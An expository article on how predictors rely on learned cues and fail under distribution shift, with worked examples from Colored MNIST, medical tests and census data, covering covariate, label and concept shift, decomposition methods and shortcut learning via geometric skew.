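# Learned Cues under Distribution Shift: Failure, Detection and Robustness

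## Cues, outcomes and how a learner weights them

A predictor is anything that uses what it can observe to infer what it can't, such as a rat that expects a shock after a light, a doctor who reads a scan, or a neural network that sorts photographs. It learns from past cases which signs go with which results, then applies this to new cases. Distribution shift is any difference between the two sets of cases in how often signs and results occur, separately or together. When a sign no longer goes with the same result, a predictor that still relies on it makes errors, sometimes more than random guessing would, and its output may still look normal. Psychologists developed much of the vocabulary for this problem, and psychologists and engineers independently arrived at one of its basic equations.

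A cue is an observed feature that a learner uses to predict an outcome. Machine-learning papers call it a feature or a covariate. The outcome is the event or value that the learner is trying to predict, and a known outcome is called a label. An environment is a setting, such as one hospital or one year, with its own joint distribution of cues and outcomes (how often each combination occurs).

### Cue validity

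Cue validity is the probability that a cue's indication is right in a given environment. If rain follows dark clouds eight times in ten in one place, dark clouds have a validity of 80% as a sign of rain there. Validity depends on the environment as well as the cue, so the figure might be 40% somewhere else.

The idea goes back to the psychologist Egon Brunswik, who studied how people perceive objects from unreliable sensory evidence. He used the term "ecological validity" for the probabilistic relation, such as a correlation, between the information that reaches the senses and the distant object it comes from (Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science). He also wrote of the "equivocality of relationships" between objects and cues, meaning that the same object can produce different cues and different objects can produce the same cue (reprinted in Brunswik Society, 2022). The term "cue-validity"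 appears in the title of *Ecological cue-validity of proximity and of other Gestalt factors* (Brunswik and Kamiya, 1953), a paper on the grouping of visual elements. Many psychologists now use "ecological validity" to mean the degree to which a laboratory finding generalizes to the outside world, which is easy to confuse with Brunswik's sense.

Brunswik measured validity as a correlation, whereas the definition above uses a probability. When the cue and the outcome each take two equally common values, the correlation is twice the probability minus one. A cue that is right 75% of the time has a correlation of 0.5 with the outcome, and a useless cue, which is right 50% of the time, has a correlation of zero. A cue that is right only 10% of the time has a correlation of −0.8, and a learner who predicts the opposite of what it indicates will be right 90% of the time.

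His "lens model" adds a distinction that matters throughout the study of shift, between a cue's ecological validity (how strongly it is related to the truth) and its utilization (how strongly it affects a person's judgment). The Brunswik Society (2025) describes a diagram with the cues in the middle, the true state of affairs on the left and the judgment on the right. Lines on the left represent validity, and lines on the right represent utilization. A good judge's utilization of the cues matches their validity. In the most damaging kind of shift, the cues' validity changes but the judge keeps using them as before.

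### What ordinary training assumes

In machine learning the usual way of setting the right side is empirical risk minimization, or ERM. The designer chooses a loss, a number that measures how bad a prediction is given the true outcome (half the squared difference, say), and then looks for the predictor *f* with the lowest average loss on the training cases:

minimize over *f*: (1/*n*) × Σ loss(*f*(cues of case *i*), outcome of case *i*)

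Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, describe ERM as pooling the data from all training environments and minimizing the training error using all the features. The formula has no term that separates cues that will stay valid from those that will not. With squared loss, plenty of data and a flexible enough predictor, the trained model predicts the average outcome for each combination of cues in the pooled data.

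That is the best answer available only if the cases in deployment are independent draws from the same distribution as the cases in training. A low average loss on a large sample is then good evidence of a low expected loss on the next case. Practitioners check this by testing the predictor on a randomly held-out portion of their data. But because that portion is chosen at random from the same data, it automatically meets the condition, so the test cannot reveal whether cases in deployment meet it too.

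Arjovsky and colleagues illustrate the point with MNIST, a standard collection of images of handwritten digits. The original images came from different writers under different circumstances, and the compilers shuffled them so that the training and test sets held similar mixes of writers. Arjovsky and colleagues object that data in nature do not come shuffled, and that shuffling removes the information about which regularities held from one writer to the next. In the dialogue that closes the paper, a student recalls that the researcher Zoubin Ghahramani called the assumption that training and test data share a distribution "the big lie in machine learning". That is a little harsh, because where the assumption holds, discarding a valid cue reduces accuracy without any benefit.

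### Learning from error

ERM fixes the target and leaves open how a learner reaches it. The simplest procedure for a predictor that adds up weighted cues is the delta rule, which corrects the weights after every case:

prediction = (weight₁ × cue₁) + (weight₂ × cue₂) + …

change in weight = learning rate × prediction error × cue

The prediction error is the outcome minus the prediction. The learning rate is a small positive number that sets how much a single case can change the weights. The weights of cues with positive values rise if the prediction was too low and fall if it was too high. An absent cue has the value zero, so its weight stays the same.

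The engineers Bernard Widrow and Marcian Hoff published this rule, also called the least-mean-squares rule, in 1960. *An exploration of error-driven learning in simple two-layer networks* (Hoppe, Hendriks and colleagues, 2022) explains that it is mathematically equivalent to linear regression, in that the weights approach the solution with the smallest total squared error and then fluctuate around it. The rule therefore amounts to ERM with squared loss, applied one case at a time.

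Psychologists arrived at the same rule from experiments on animals. *The widespread influence of the Rescorla-Wagner model* (Siegel and Allan, 1996) describes how several laboratories in the late 1960s found that pairing a signal with an event is not enough to make an animal learn the connection. In the best-known case, Leon Kamin trained rats to expect a shock after a light, then presented the light together with a tone before the shock. The rats learned almost nothing about the tone. Kamin's intuition was that animals learn about an event only to the extent that it surprises them, and these rats already expected the shock when they saw the light.

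Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner turned that intuition into an equation, which they presented at a conference in 1969 and published in 1972:

change in strength of cue = α × β × (λ − total strength of all cues present)

Here λ is the most strength that the event can support, α is how noticeable the cue is, and β is a learning rate. Rescorla and Wagner originally set β to 0.2 for trials on which the event occurs and 0.1 for trials on which it does not, where λ is zero. If λ is 1 when the event occurs, and α and β are merged into a single learning rate, the result is the delta rule. Sutton and Barto, in *A Temporal-Difference Model of Classical Conditioning*, credit Widrow and Hoff with describing it first. The match has limits as an account of animals. Dawson (2008) showed that the Rescorla-Wagner model and the perceptron, an early kind of artificial neural network, can predict different results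 for the same conditioning experiment although they are formally equivalent, because their algorithms differ in detail.

In both versions, the bracketed error is calculated from the total of all the cues, so each cue gains weight only for what the others leave unexplained. In Kamin's experiment, if the light already has a weight of 0.95 and the shock counts as 1, the error is 0.05. At a learning rate of 0.1, the tone then gains 0.005 from a pairing with the shock, whereas it would have gained 0.1 if it had been presented without the light.

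A cue's weight therefore does not measure its validity. Siegel and Allan describe an experiment in which Mark Gluck and Gordon Bower had people diagnose imaginary patients with either a common or a rare disease. When one particular symptom was present, the two diseases were equally likely, but people diagnosed the rare one more often. A simple network with this learning rule made the same mistake.

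### Two cues, one of which fails

The consequences are easiest to follow with two cues. Suppose a predictor must sort items into two equally common classes, coded +1 and −1. Each item has a shape and a colour, each of which points to one class. Shape is right 75% of the time in every environment. Colour is right 85% of the time in training and 10% of the time in deployment. Within each class the two cues are independent, so a misleading shape doesn't change the probability that the colour is misleading.

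The numbers come from Colored MNIST, a test that Arjovsky and colleagues built from handwritten digits. It has two training environments; colour matches the outcome 80% of the time in one and 90% in the other. *Invariant Risk Minimization Games* (2020) gives their size as 30,000 images each, so colour matches the outcome in 85% of the pooled images. In *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) reduced the images to the two bits used here.

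Start both weights at zero, set the learning rate to 0.1, and run the delta rule on five training items.

| Trial | Outcome | Shape | Colour | Prediction | Error | New shape weight | New colour weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | 0 | +1 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 2 | −1 | +1 | −1 | 0 | −1 | 0.00 | 0.20 |
| 3 | +1 | +1 | +1 | 0.20 | +0.80 | 0.08 | 0.28 |
| 4 | +1 | +1 | −1 | −0.20 | +1.20 | 0.20 | 0.16 |
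| 5 | +1 | −1 | +1 | −0.04 | +1.04 | 0.10 | 0.26 |

When the cues agree (trials 1 and 3), their weights rise together. When they disagree, the weight of the cue that was right rises by exactly as much as the other's falls. Over a long run, colour alone is right on about 21 of every hundred items and shape alone on about 11, so colour's weight becomes larger.

The weights settle, on average, where the remaining error no longer correlates with either cue. The correlations with the outcome are 0.5 for shape and 0.7 for colour, and the cues correlate with each other at 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35, which gives two equations:

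shape weight + 0.35 × colour weight = 0.5

0.35 × shape weight + colour weight = 0.7

The solution has a weight of 0.29 on shape and 0.60 on colour. As the only cue, shape would have had a weight of 0.5. The prediction is 0.89 when both cues point to +1, and 0.31 when colour points to +1 and shape to −1. Kamath and colleagues report these values for ERM on this problem.

Probability theory leads to the same place and shows why no better training predictor exists. The odds of a cue are the chance that it is right divided by the chance that it is wrong. Take the natural logarithm, and the evidence from cues that are independent given the outcome simply adds up:

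shape: ln(0.75 / 0.25) = 1.10

colour: ln(0.85 / 0.15) = 1.73

The two classes are equally common, so the prior adds nothing to the total. When the cues agree, the total is 2.83, which gives a probability of 94% for the class they indicate. When they disagree, the total is 0.64 in favour of the class that colour indicates, a probability of 65%. Shape can lower the confidence from 94% to 65%, but it can never change the answer. The best training predictor uses both cues but gives the same answers as one that uses only colour, and it is right 85% of the time.

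In deployment its answers still follow colour.

| Which cues are right | Share of training cases | Share of deployment cases |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 63.75% | 7.5% |
| Only shape | 11.25% | 67.5% |
| Only colour | 21.25% | 2.5% |
| Neither | 3.75% | 22.5% |

Adding the rows in which colour is right gives the accuracy of a predictor that uses colour alone, which is 85% in training and 10% in deployment. A predictor that uses shape alone is right 75% of the time in both. Arjovsky and colleagues saw a similar drop with a real neural network, whose accuracy fell from 87.4% to 17.1%.

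Colour is still informative here. Someone who knew of the reversal could predict the opposite of what colour used to indicate and be right 90% of the time, which is more accurate than the old predictor ever was. The old predictor does badly because it gives colour a weight of +1.73, while the new environment calls for −2.20. Kamath and colleagues point out that its squared loss is now 0.985, worse than the 0.5 of a predictor that outputs zero for every item, favouring neither label.

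A cue can do harm even when it doesn't decide the model's answers. Kamath and colleagues also work through a version in which, during training, shape is right 90% of the time and colour 75% or 80%. ERM follows shape whenever the cues disagree, so its accuracy doesn't change when colour is reversed. But its loss rises from about 0.15 to 0.28, because the reversed colour cue shifts its confidence in the wrong direction.

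Nobody would have picked the shape-only predictor from the training evidence, because it is ten points worse on any random test set. It would still have been the worse choice if colour's validity had dropped to 80% instead of collapsing, since the break-even point is 75%.

When each of the two cues is a single bit, the arithmetic fully explains why the weaker cue had no effect on the answers. A network that learns from pixels might favour colour for additional reasons, for instance because colour is easier to pick up.

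A person could detect this shift without labels by counting how often the two cues agree. Each cue by itself looks the same as before, with half the items in each colour and half in each shape, but the cues agree on 67.5% of items in training and on 30% in deployment. The count would not show which cue had changed, because the cues would also agree on 30% of items if colour had stayed at 85% and shape had dropped to about 21%.

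The training data contained a hint of the problem that the designer could have used beforehand. Colour matched the outcome 80% of the time in one training environment and 90% in the other, while shape matched it 75% of the time in both. Pooling the two environments averaged away the difference in how often colour matched.

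## The kinds of distribution shift

In the two-cue example, the colour cue reversed between training and deployment, but deployment can differ from training in other ways. One class could become rarer, or difficult items more common, while shape and colour still indicated the same classes as before. Researchers distinguish these cases by splitting the joint distribution into two factors and checking which one changed.

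Write X for the cues and Y for the outcome. There are two ways to make the split, and both hold for any data:

P(X, Y) = P(X) × P(Y | X)

P(X, Y) = P(Y) × P(X | Y)

P(X) is how often each combination of cues occurs, and P(Y | X) is how often each outcome occurs among cases with the same cues. P(Y) is how often each outcome occurs, and P(X | Y) is how often each combination of cues occurs among cases with the same outcome.

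Covariate shift is a change in P(X) that leaves P(Y | X) unchanged. Suppose that shape and colour disagree on 70% of items in deployment instead of 32.5%, while items with any given shape and colour belong to each class as often as before. The old predictor is still right on 94% of the items where the cues agree and on 65% of the others. Its accuracy drops from 85% to 74% because the cues now disagree on more of the items. The relation it learned between the cues and the class still holds, and no predictor limited to these two cues could do better.

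Label shift is a change in P(Y) while P(X | Y) stays the same. During an influenza epidemic, for example, a larger share of a doctor's patients have influenza, but coughing is as common as before both among patients who have it and among those who don't.

Concept shift is a change in P(Y | X), whether or not P(X) also changes. The reversal of colour is a concept shift because, when both cues indicate +1, 94% of items belong to that class in training and 25% in deployment.

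Gardner, Popović and Schmidt (2023) write in *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* that almost all real shifts are an unknown mixture of the three kinds. They use "label shift" loosely, for any change in P(Y), which affects how their results compare with those of other work.

### A label shift worked through

Suppose 1,000 people in each of two populations take a medical test. The test comes back positive for 90% of the people who have a condition (its sensitivity) and negative for 90% of those who don't (its specificity).

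| | Half have the condition | A tenth have it |
|---|---|---|
| Correct positives | 450 | 90 |
| False positives | 50 | 90 |
| Share of positives that are right | 90% | 50% |
| Share of negatives that are right | 90% | 98.8% |
| Overall accuracy | 90% | 90% |

The test and its overall accuracy are the same in both populations. A positive result is less likely to be correct in the second because the 10% error rate among healthy people applies to 900 of them instead of 500. In log-odds, a positive result adds ln(0.9 / 0.1) = 2.20 in both populations. The prior adds nothing when half the people have the condition, but it adds ln(0.1 / 0.9) = −2.20 when a tenth do. The total is then zero, which corresponds to a probability of 50%.

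A model that learned in the first population to report a 90% risk after a positive result would still report 90% in the second, where that would be far too high. Overall accuracy wouldn't reveal the problem. It is a weak measure in the second population anyway, because a doctor who told everyone they were healthy would also be right 90% of the time.

Strictly defined, this is also a concept shift, because P(Y | X) has changed. Label shift has its own name because the new frequency of the outcome explains the whole change, so a user can correct for it without relearning what the cues mean.

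### Causes, effects and missing causes

Which factor is likely to stay fixed depends on what causes what. A disease causes a test result, so a doctor who diagnoses the disease from the test is predicting a cause from its effect, which is called anticausal prediction. A farmer who predicts the wheat harvest from rainfall is predicting an effect from its cause, which is called causal prediction. Researchers usually assume that the process by which a cause produces its effect doesn't depend on how common the cause is. For example, a disease can become rarer without any change in the chemistry of the test, and rain can affect wheat in the same way even if wet years become rarer.

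If that assumption holds, a change in how common the causes are produces covariate shift in causal prediction and label shift in anticausal prediction. The farmer's rule still works, while the doctor's needs adjusting even though no mechanism has changed. The two-cue example contains both directions. In the original version, Arjovsky and colleagues computed each label from the digit, with some random errors, and then chose the colour from the label, so shape is a cause of the outcome and colour is an effect.

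A cause that is missing from the data can also make the link appear to change. If U is the missing cause, then

P(Y | X) = Σ over u: P(Y | X, u) × P(u | X)

so P(Y | X) can change when the frequency of U changes among cases with the same cues. Suppose, with invented figures, that in every state 90% of forty-year-olds with a degree have jobs, and 60% of those without. Where 20% of forty-year-olds have degrees, 66% of them have jobs; where 60% have degrees, 78% do. A model with age as its only cue faces a concept shift between the two states. A model that also has education as a cue faces only a covariate shift.

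Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, deliberately created this situation with US census data. They trained a model to predict employment in West Virginia without using education as a cue. The model was 70% accurate on its training distribution and 61% accurate in Maryland, where people tend to be more educated. When they added education and retrained the model on West Virginia alone, its accuracy in Maryland rose to 70%.

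In *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, Liu, Wang and colleagues looked for a missing cause in a shift they had not constructed. They trained a model on data from California to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. It did much worse in Puerto Rico, particularly for college-educated people in business, legal and educational jobs. They guessed that language mattered in such work, so they added a census measure of English proficiency, which raised accuracy in Puerto Rico from 71.8% to 79.7%. The same measure made no significant difference in South Dakota, so the missing cause depends on which two places are compared. Designers who cannot measure the missing cause directly may still have data that can serve as a proxy.

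### Timing, and inputs of a new kind

Concept shift over time is called concept drift, and it can be abrupt, gradual or recurring. Colour's validity might drop from 85% to 10% overnight because a factory switched paints. It might instead fall by one percentage point a month, so that colour would take ten months to become no better than shape, and no single month's drop would look alarming. Or it might reverse every winter and recover every spring. A recurring change makes an old model useful again, and anyone who had discarded that model would have to relearn it. A drift detector that catches an abrupt change quickly can be slow to detect a gradual one.

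A changed link also differs from a new kind of input. If a green item appears among items that have always been red or blue, there was no learned link between green and either class that could have changed. In the notation above, the training data do not define P(Y | X) for cues that never occurred in them.

Cai and colleagues show why the distinction matters. Their employment model, trained only on people aged 25 or under, was 66% accurate in the general population. Training on more people of all ages raised this to 73%. In another version, the training data covered all ages but included too many young people. That model was 69% accurate in the general population, and reweighting the same data raised this to 80%. Both are covariate shifts, but reweighting could not have fixed the first model, because its training data contained no older people to give more weight to.

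### One fall with several explanations

The definitions look clean, yet the same loss of performance can fit more than one of them. Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2022), in *Why did the Model Fail?*, give a small example. A model predicts Y as φ times X, where φ is a fixed number, and its loss is the squared error. In one world Y causes X: Y varies around a mean μ with a variance of 1, and X is Y plus random noise. In the other world X causes Y: X varies around μ in the same way, and Y is X plus noise. Now let the mean move from μ₁ to μ₂. In both worlds the average loss changes by

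(1 − φ)² × (μ₂² − μ₁²)

If φ is 0.5 and the mean moves from 0 to 2, the loss rises by exactly 1 in both worlds, although the first has a label shift and the second a covariate shift. The average cue and the average outcome also move from 0 to 2 in both, so one couldn't tell the two shifts apart from those averages.

Labelled cases from both environments would help distinguish the two worlds, because P(X | Y) stays fixed in the first and P(Y | X) stays fixed in the second. This check would fail if both distributions had changed. Observations alone do not in general reveal which way causation runs, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that attributing a shift correctly requires knowing how the data arise.

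The two-cue example has the same difficulty. Between training and deployment the mix of cues changes (they disagree more often) and so does the link between the cues and the outcome. Changing one factor at a time gives these accuracies:

| | Old link | New link |
|---|---|---|
| Old mix of cues | 85% | 18% |
| New mix of cues | 74% | 10% |

The new mix accounts for 11 points of the drop if it is applied first and 8 if it is applied second, which leaves 64 or 67 points for the new link. Neither split reflects how the items were generated. Only the rule for choosing a colour given the label changed, and it accounts for all 75 points because it also determines how often the cues agree.

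### Splitting the fall into parts

Cai and colleagues avoid choosing an order by comparing the two links only on cases that both environments share. Their method, which they call DISDE, begins with a classifier that tries to tell training cases from deployment cases by their cues. Cases that it cannot place with confidence are common in both environments. They weight the data towards this overlap, S, measure the loss there under each link, and write the total rise in loss as a sum:

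(loss on S, old link − training loss) + (loss on S, new link − loss on S, old link) + (deployment loss − loss on S, new link)

The first bracket covers hard but familiar cases that have become more common, the second covers the changed link, and the third covers cases that were rare or absent in training. With their formula for the overlap, the two-cue example's 75 points split into 5.6, 65.5 and 3.9, respectively.

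If the first part is large, reweighting the old data may help. If the middle part is large, the model needs new labels or new cues, and if the last part is large, it needs examples of the unfamiliar cases. The method requires only enough labelled cases from deployment to measure performance. Cai and colleagues admit that the division between the first and last parts can be somewhat arbitrary.

Zhang and colleagues use the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint gain. They average each factor's contribution over every order in which the factors could change. For the table above, this method attributes 9.5 points to the mix of cues and 65.5 to the link. But they take their factors from a causal graph, a diagram of which variables cause which, and with the right graph the method would attribute all 75 points to the colour rule.

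They tested the method on a model that predicts deaths in intensive care, trained on hospitals in the American Midwest and used in the South. They had deliberately removed many older patients from the training data so that they would know one cause of the rise in error. The method attributed 29.5% of the rise to the age distribution. After they added more older patients to the training data, the gap between the regions narrowed by 36.6%.

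Few people have a causal graph they would trust for a hospital database. In *A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies*, Feng, Singh and colleagues (2024) present a method that doesn't need one. They split the change in performance into a part due to the cues and a part due to the outcome given the cues, then score each variable by how well an assumed shift in that variable explains where performance changed. The method still requires an assumption about the form of the shift, for instance that a family history of disease comes before the other diagnoses. Feng and colleagues point out that economists have long used a similar method, the Oaxaca-Blinder decomposition, to split a difference in income between two groups into a part due to the groups' characteristics and a part due to how those characteristics relate to income.

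Average performance can also hide a large drop for a few people. In *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, Singh, Xia and colleagues therefore look first for subgroups on which the model's performance drops unacceptably, and then for the variables that explain the drop.

### How common each kind is

Liu and colleagues applied DISDE to five tables of census and traffic data in 2023, mostly comparing one place with another. They attribute more than half of the fall to a changed link in 87.2% of 169 pairs of environments. The paper's introduction puts the share at 80%, and describes the 169 both as all the possible pairs and as those that lost more than 8 points of accuracy, so the exact figure deserves little weight. They also picked seven pairs to show the range:

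| Outcome | Training → deployment | Fall in accuracy (points) | Share due to changed link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi ride over 30 minutes | New York City → Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% |
| Income over $50,000 | California → Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% |
| Change of address | Mississippi → Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% |
| Public health insurance | Nebraska → Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% |
| Severe road accident | California → Oregon | 21.6 | 60% |
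| Public health insurance | New York, 2010 → 2017 | 6.4 | 13% |
| Income over $50,000 | Younger → older Californians | 11.2 | 0% |

Liu and colleagues created the last pair artificially, by resampling one state's data to produce a covariate shift. Among the natural shifts, covariate shift was prominent only in the comparisons between years.

Later work has similar results. A 2025 revision of the same study, *Rethinking Distribution Shifts* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023), covers eight datasets and 172 pairs, and concept shift is still the most prevalent kind. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2024) applies the same decomposition to 7,650 shifts between US states and also describes concept shift as prevalent in tabular data. The studies share authors, a method and much of their census data, so they don't confirm the finding independently.

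TableShift gives a different impression. Gardner and colleagues assembled 15 yes-or-no prediction tasks from health, finance, education and public policy, keeping only those on which a well-tuned model performed significantly differently after the shift. Performance fell by between 1.25 points, for predicting income in another region, and 34.49 points, for predicting whether pupils at another school will answer the next question correctly. The size of the drop correlated with the change in how often each outcome occurred (0.71), but had no clear relation to their measure of concept shift. They suggest that covariate shift may cause most of the remaining drop, but call this exploratory.

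Some of the disagreement probably comes from differences in how the methods classify shifts. In the invented example of the two states, the employment rate rises from 66% to 78% because more people have degrees. Gardner and colleagues' measure would correctly record a change in the frequency of the outcome, and DISDE would correctly record a changed link between age and employment. Liu and colleagues' split has no separate category for label shift, while Gardner and colleagues count any change in P(Y) as label shift, even if P(X | Y) has also changed.

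The choice of tasks also matters. Most of Liu and colleagues' pairs compare different places, whereas many TableShift tasks separate people by something like disability, insurance or credit risk, which can greatly change the frequency of the outcome. The four TableShift tasks with the largest changes in that frequency also have the largest losses. Neither collection is a random sample of deployed systems, but together they show that preparing a tabular model only for covariate shift often means preparing for the wrong problem.

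### Why images and tables differ

Much of the research on distribution shift has nevertheless concentrated on covariate shift, a more reasonable priority for images than for tabular data. Liu and colleagues attribute the difference to how the labels arise. People usually label a photograph by looking at it, so most of what determines the label is in the pixels, and the same picture should get the same label anywhere unless the labelling is poor. A row in a census table leaves out much of what determines a person's income, and these missing causes vary from place to place.

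Zhang and colleagues found the expected pattern in Camelyon17, a tumour-detection dataset of tissue images from five hospitals. Pathologists had labelled the images by examining them. When a model trained on one hospital's images lost accuracy at another, the method attributed most of the loss to covariate shift. The explanation should not extend to every image task, however. A scan does not contain everything that determines whether a patient will be alive in five years, so a model that predicts survival from scans lacks some of the causes, as an income model does.

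The features a network extracts from an image may not determine the label, even when the pixels do. Cai and colleagues studied networks that classify land use in satellite images, trained on images from before 2013 and tested on images from 2016 onwards. For an ordinary network, most of the fall in accuracy came from changes in how often its features occurred. They compared it with a network trained to favour features that look alike in both periods. This second network lost less accuracy to changes in the features, but the link between its features and the label changed more, and it was no more accurate on the later images than the ordinary network.

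## Spurious cues and why learners rely on them

Most researchers would call colour the spurious cue in the two-cue example, but they mean different things by "spurious". Statisticians call a correlation spurious if it comes from chance or a shared cause rather than from one variable causing the other. Many machine-learning researchers mean that the link between the cue and the outcome changes between environments. Others mean that the designer did not want the model to use the cue.

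Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, reviewed 287 papers to find out why researchers object to spurious correlations. Researchers based their objection on causation in only 12 papers (4%). In 126 (44%) they objected that the correlation fails on new data, in 104 (36%) that it is irrelevant to the task, in 80 (28%) that using it does harm, and in 53 (18%) that a human wouldn't use it. Some papers are counted under several objections. Whether a cue is irrelevant, or one that no human would use, depends largely on what the designer intended.

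### Not causal, not stable, not intended

A cue can be spurious in one of these senses and perfectly respectable in another.

| Cue → outcome | Does the cue cause the outcome? | Is the link stable? | Would the designer want it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness of the night → tidal range | No | Yes | Perhaps |
| Medical test → disease | No | Yes, while the disease stays equally common | Yes |
| English proficiency → income | Probably | No | Yes |
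| Word such as "not" → contradiction between two sentences | Partly | No | Only with the rest of the sentence |
| Metal marker on an X-ray → pneumonia | No | No | No |

Bell and Wang use tides as an example. The phase of the moon affects both the tide and the light at night, so changing the tide would not brighten the sky. A model that predicted tides from moonlight might still do reasonably well, because the moon's cycle is stable.

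Symptoms and test results are effects of the disease, and an effect is often the best cue available. Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues (2012) give the example of handwritten digits in *On Causal and Anticausal Learning*. A person's intention to write a 7 produces the image, so the label causes the pixels. Banning every non-causal cue would leave a digit classifier with no inputs. (Colored MNIST is an exception, because Arjovsky and colleagues computed the label from the digit.) In *Generalization in anti-causal learning*, Kilbertus, Parascandolo and Schölkopf (2018) consider most machine-learning tasks to be ones where the label causes the input.

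But an effect can stop being a reliable predictor of its cause when something else changes it. For example, dipping a thermometer in hot tea raises its reading whether or not anyone has a fever. *Invariant Models for Causal Transfer Learning* (2015) gives a genetic example, in which the activity of one gene is predicted from that of others. When experimenters intervened on a gene that was an effect of the target, or shared a cause with it, that gene became a poor predictor, while genes that were causes of the target remained good predictors after an intervention.

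A feature that affects the outcome can also be an unstable predictor. English proficiency presumably affects what people earn, but adding it to the income model helped in Puerto Rico and made no significant difference in South Dakota.

Many cues in language are partly spurious and partly relevant. Researchers often test whether a model can tell that one sentence contradicts another, using sentences they pay crowdworkers to write. *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021) reports that negation words are associated with contradiction in such data, but not in text produced under more natural conditions. A model that answers "contradiction" whenever it sees "not" has therefore learned an unstable cue. But deleting "not" from "the man is not asleep" can change the right answer, so a model that ignored the word would also make mistakes. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language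 Alike?* (2022) distinguishes features like this one from those that are irrelevant to the label, and argues that the first kind is more common in language tasks.

Correlation alone can't distinguish the two types. In *Informativeness and Invariance*, Eisenstein (2022) uses a toy grammar to show that a word can correlate with a label even if changing the word would never change the label, and that a label can depend on a word without correlating with it. He concludes that identifying the harmful correlations requires domain knowledge.

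The designer's intention is no more reliable a guide to which cues are spurious. ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, has a class for the tench, a freshwater fish. Bell and Wang reproduce a picture from this class in which an angler holds up the catch. The angler counts as irrelevant only because ImageNet has a label for the fish but not for the person holding it.

For distribution shift, the most important meaning of "spurious" is "unstable". *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* (Eastwood et al., 2023) defines a feature as stable if the distribution of the outcome given that feature is the same in every environment. This definition is so strict that even a medical test with fixed error rates becomes unstable if the disease becomes rarer. Whether a feature is stable also depends on which environments are included. Bell and Wang point out that every correlation fails in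 some conceivable environment, and that researchers rarely specify which environments they mean.

A workable compromise is to call a cue spurious if it predicts the outcome in training but its link to the outcome can change while the outcome's causes work the same way. Colour in the two-cue example meets this definition because repainting alone can change its link to the outcome.

Spurious cues in this sense still carry information. If colour is right with probability *v* in some environment and shape is right 75% of the time, the best predictor for that environment uses whichever cue is more informative, and its accuracy is the largest of 75%, *v* and 1 − *v*. Ignoring colour therefore lowers accuracy only when *v* is below 25% or above 75%. Bombari and Mondelli (2025), in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, prove a related trade-off, which implies that relying on a spurious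 feature can reduce error on new data from the training distribution.

### Shortcuts in easy tasks

In the two-cue example, using colour made sense for ERM because shape was wrong a quarter of the time. But in many real tasks, classifiers rely on spurious cues even when a reliable cue would be enough. A cow's shape is enough to identify it, yet classifiers trained on photographs of cows on grass and camels on sand make mistakes when the backgrounds are swapped. Researchers call this shortcut learning. *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) defines shortcuts as spurious correlations that work well for a model on standard benchmarks but poorly in harder tests.

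Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*, asked why this happens even when the task gives the learner every advantage. They studied a linear classifier, which adds up weighted cues and predicts the class from the sign of the total:

score = (shape weights × shape cues) + (colour weight × colour cue) + constant

In the photographs, "shape" stands for the animal and "colour" for the background. Shape may consist of many measurements, while colour takes only two values. Nagarajan and colleagues designed the task to rule out the usual explanations for why a classifier relies on colour. Shape determines the class perfectly, has the same distribution in every environment, and is independent of colour within each class. The classifier also receives shape and colour as separate inputs, so it doesn't have to learn to separate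 them.

Under these conditions it is surprisingly hard to see why colour should matter at all. Suppose that shape is a single number equal to the outcome, +1 or −1, and that colour matches the outcome in 85% of training cases. Many combinations of weights sort every case correctly. On data that a linear classifier can separate, gradient descent (repeatedly nudging the weights in the direction that reduces the loss) with the usual classification losses converges in the long run to one particular solution, the max-margin classifier. Apart from an overall scale, this is the one with the smallest weights that still give every training case a score of at least 1 on the correct side. Here that means

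shape weight + colour weight ≥ 1 (where colour is right)

shape weight − colour weight ≥ 1 (where colour is wrong)

The smallest weights that satisfy both are 1 for shape and 0 for colour. This holds however rarely colour is wrong, as long as it is wrong at least once in each class. The max-margin classifier ignores colour, so maximising the margin can't explain why real classifiers use it.

### Geometric skew

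Real shapes are not all equally clear. If colour is usually right, far more training cases fall in the group where it is right, and a larger group is likely to contain more unclear shapes. Suppose the least clear shape has a value of 0.2 (with the sign of its class) in the large group and 1 in the small one. The conditions become

0.2 × shape weight + colour weight ≥ 1

shape weight − colour weight ≥ 1

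A classifier that uses only shape needs a weight of 5 to satisfy the first line. If it also uses colour, a shape weight of 1.67 and a colour weight of 0.67 are enough. The size of the weights (the square root of the sum of their squares) is then 1.80 instead of 5, so the max-margin classifier uses colour. If colour is then reversed, an item with a shape value of 0.2 gets a score of 0.33 − 0.67 = −0.33 and ends up in the wrong class, although shape alone would have classified it correctly.

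Nagarajan and colleagues call the underlying imbalance a geometric skew. They measure it by the ratio *r* of two sizes, the shape weights needed to classify the small group alone and those needed to classify everything. When colour is coded as ±1, they prove that

1 − 2√*r* ≤ colour weight ≤ 1/*r* − 1

If *r* is 0.01, the colour weight is at least 0.8. If *r* is 1, meaning the small group is as hard as the whole, the colour weight is at most zero. In the example, *r* is 0.2, so the colour weight must lie between 0.11 and 4, and its actual value is 0.67.

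The argument holds only if larger samples are harder to classify from shape. Nagarajan and colleagues checked this on MNIST and on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, and found that the max-margin weights grow with the number of training images. They don't prove why, but they suspect that larger samples contain rarer and more difficult images.

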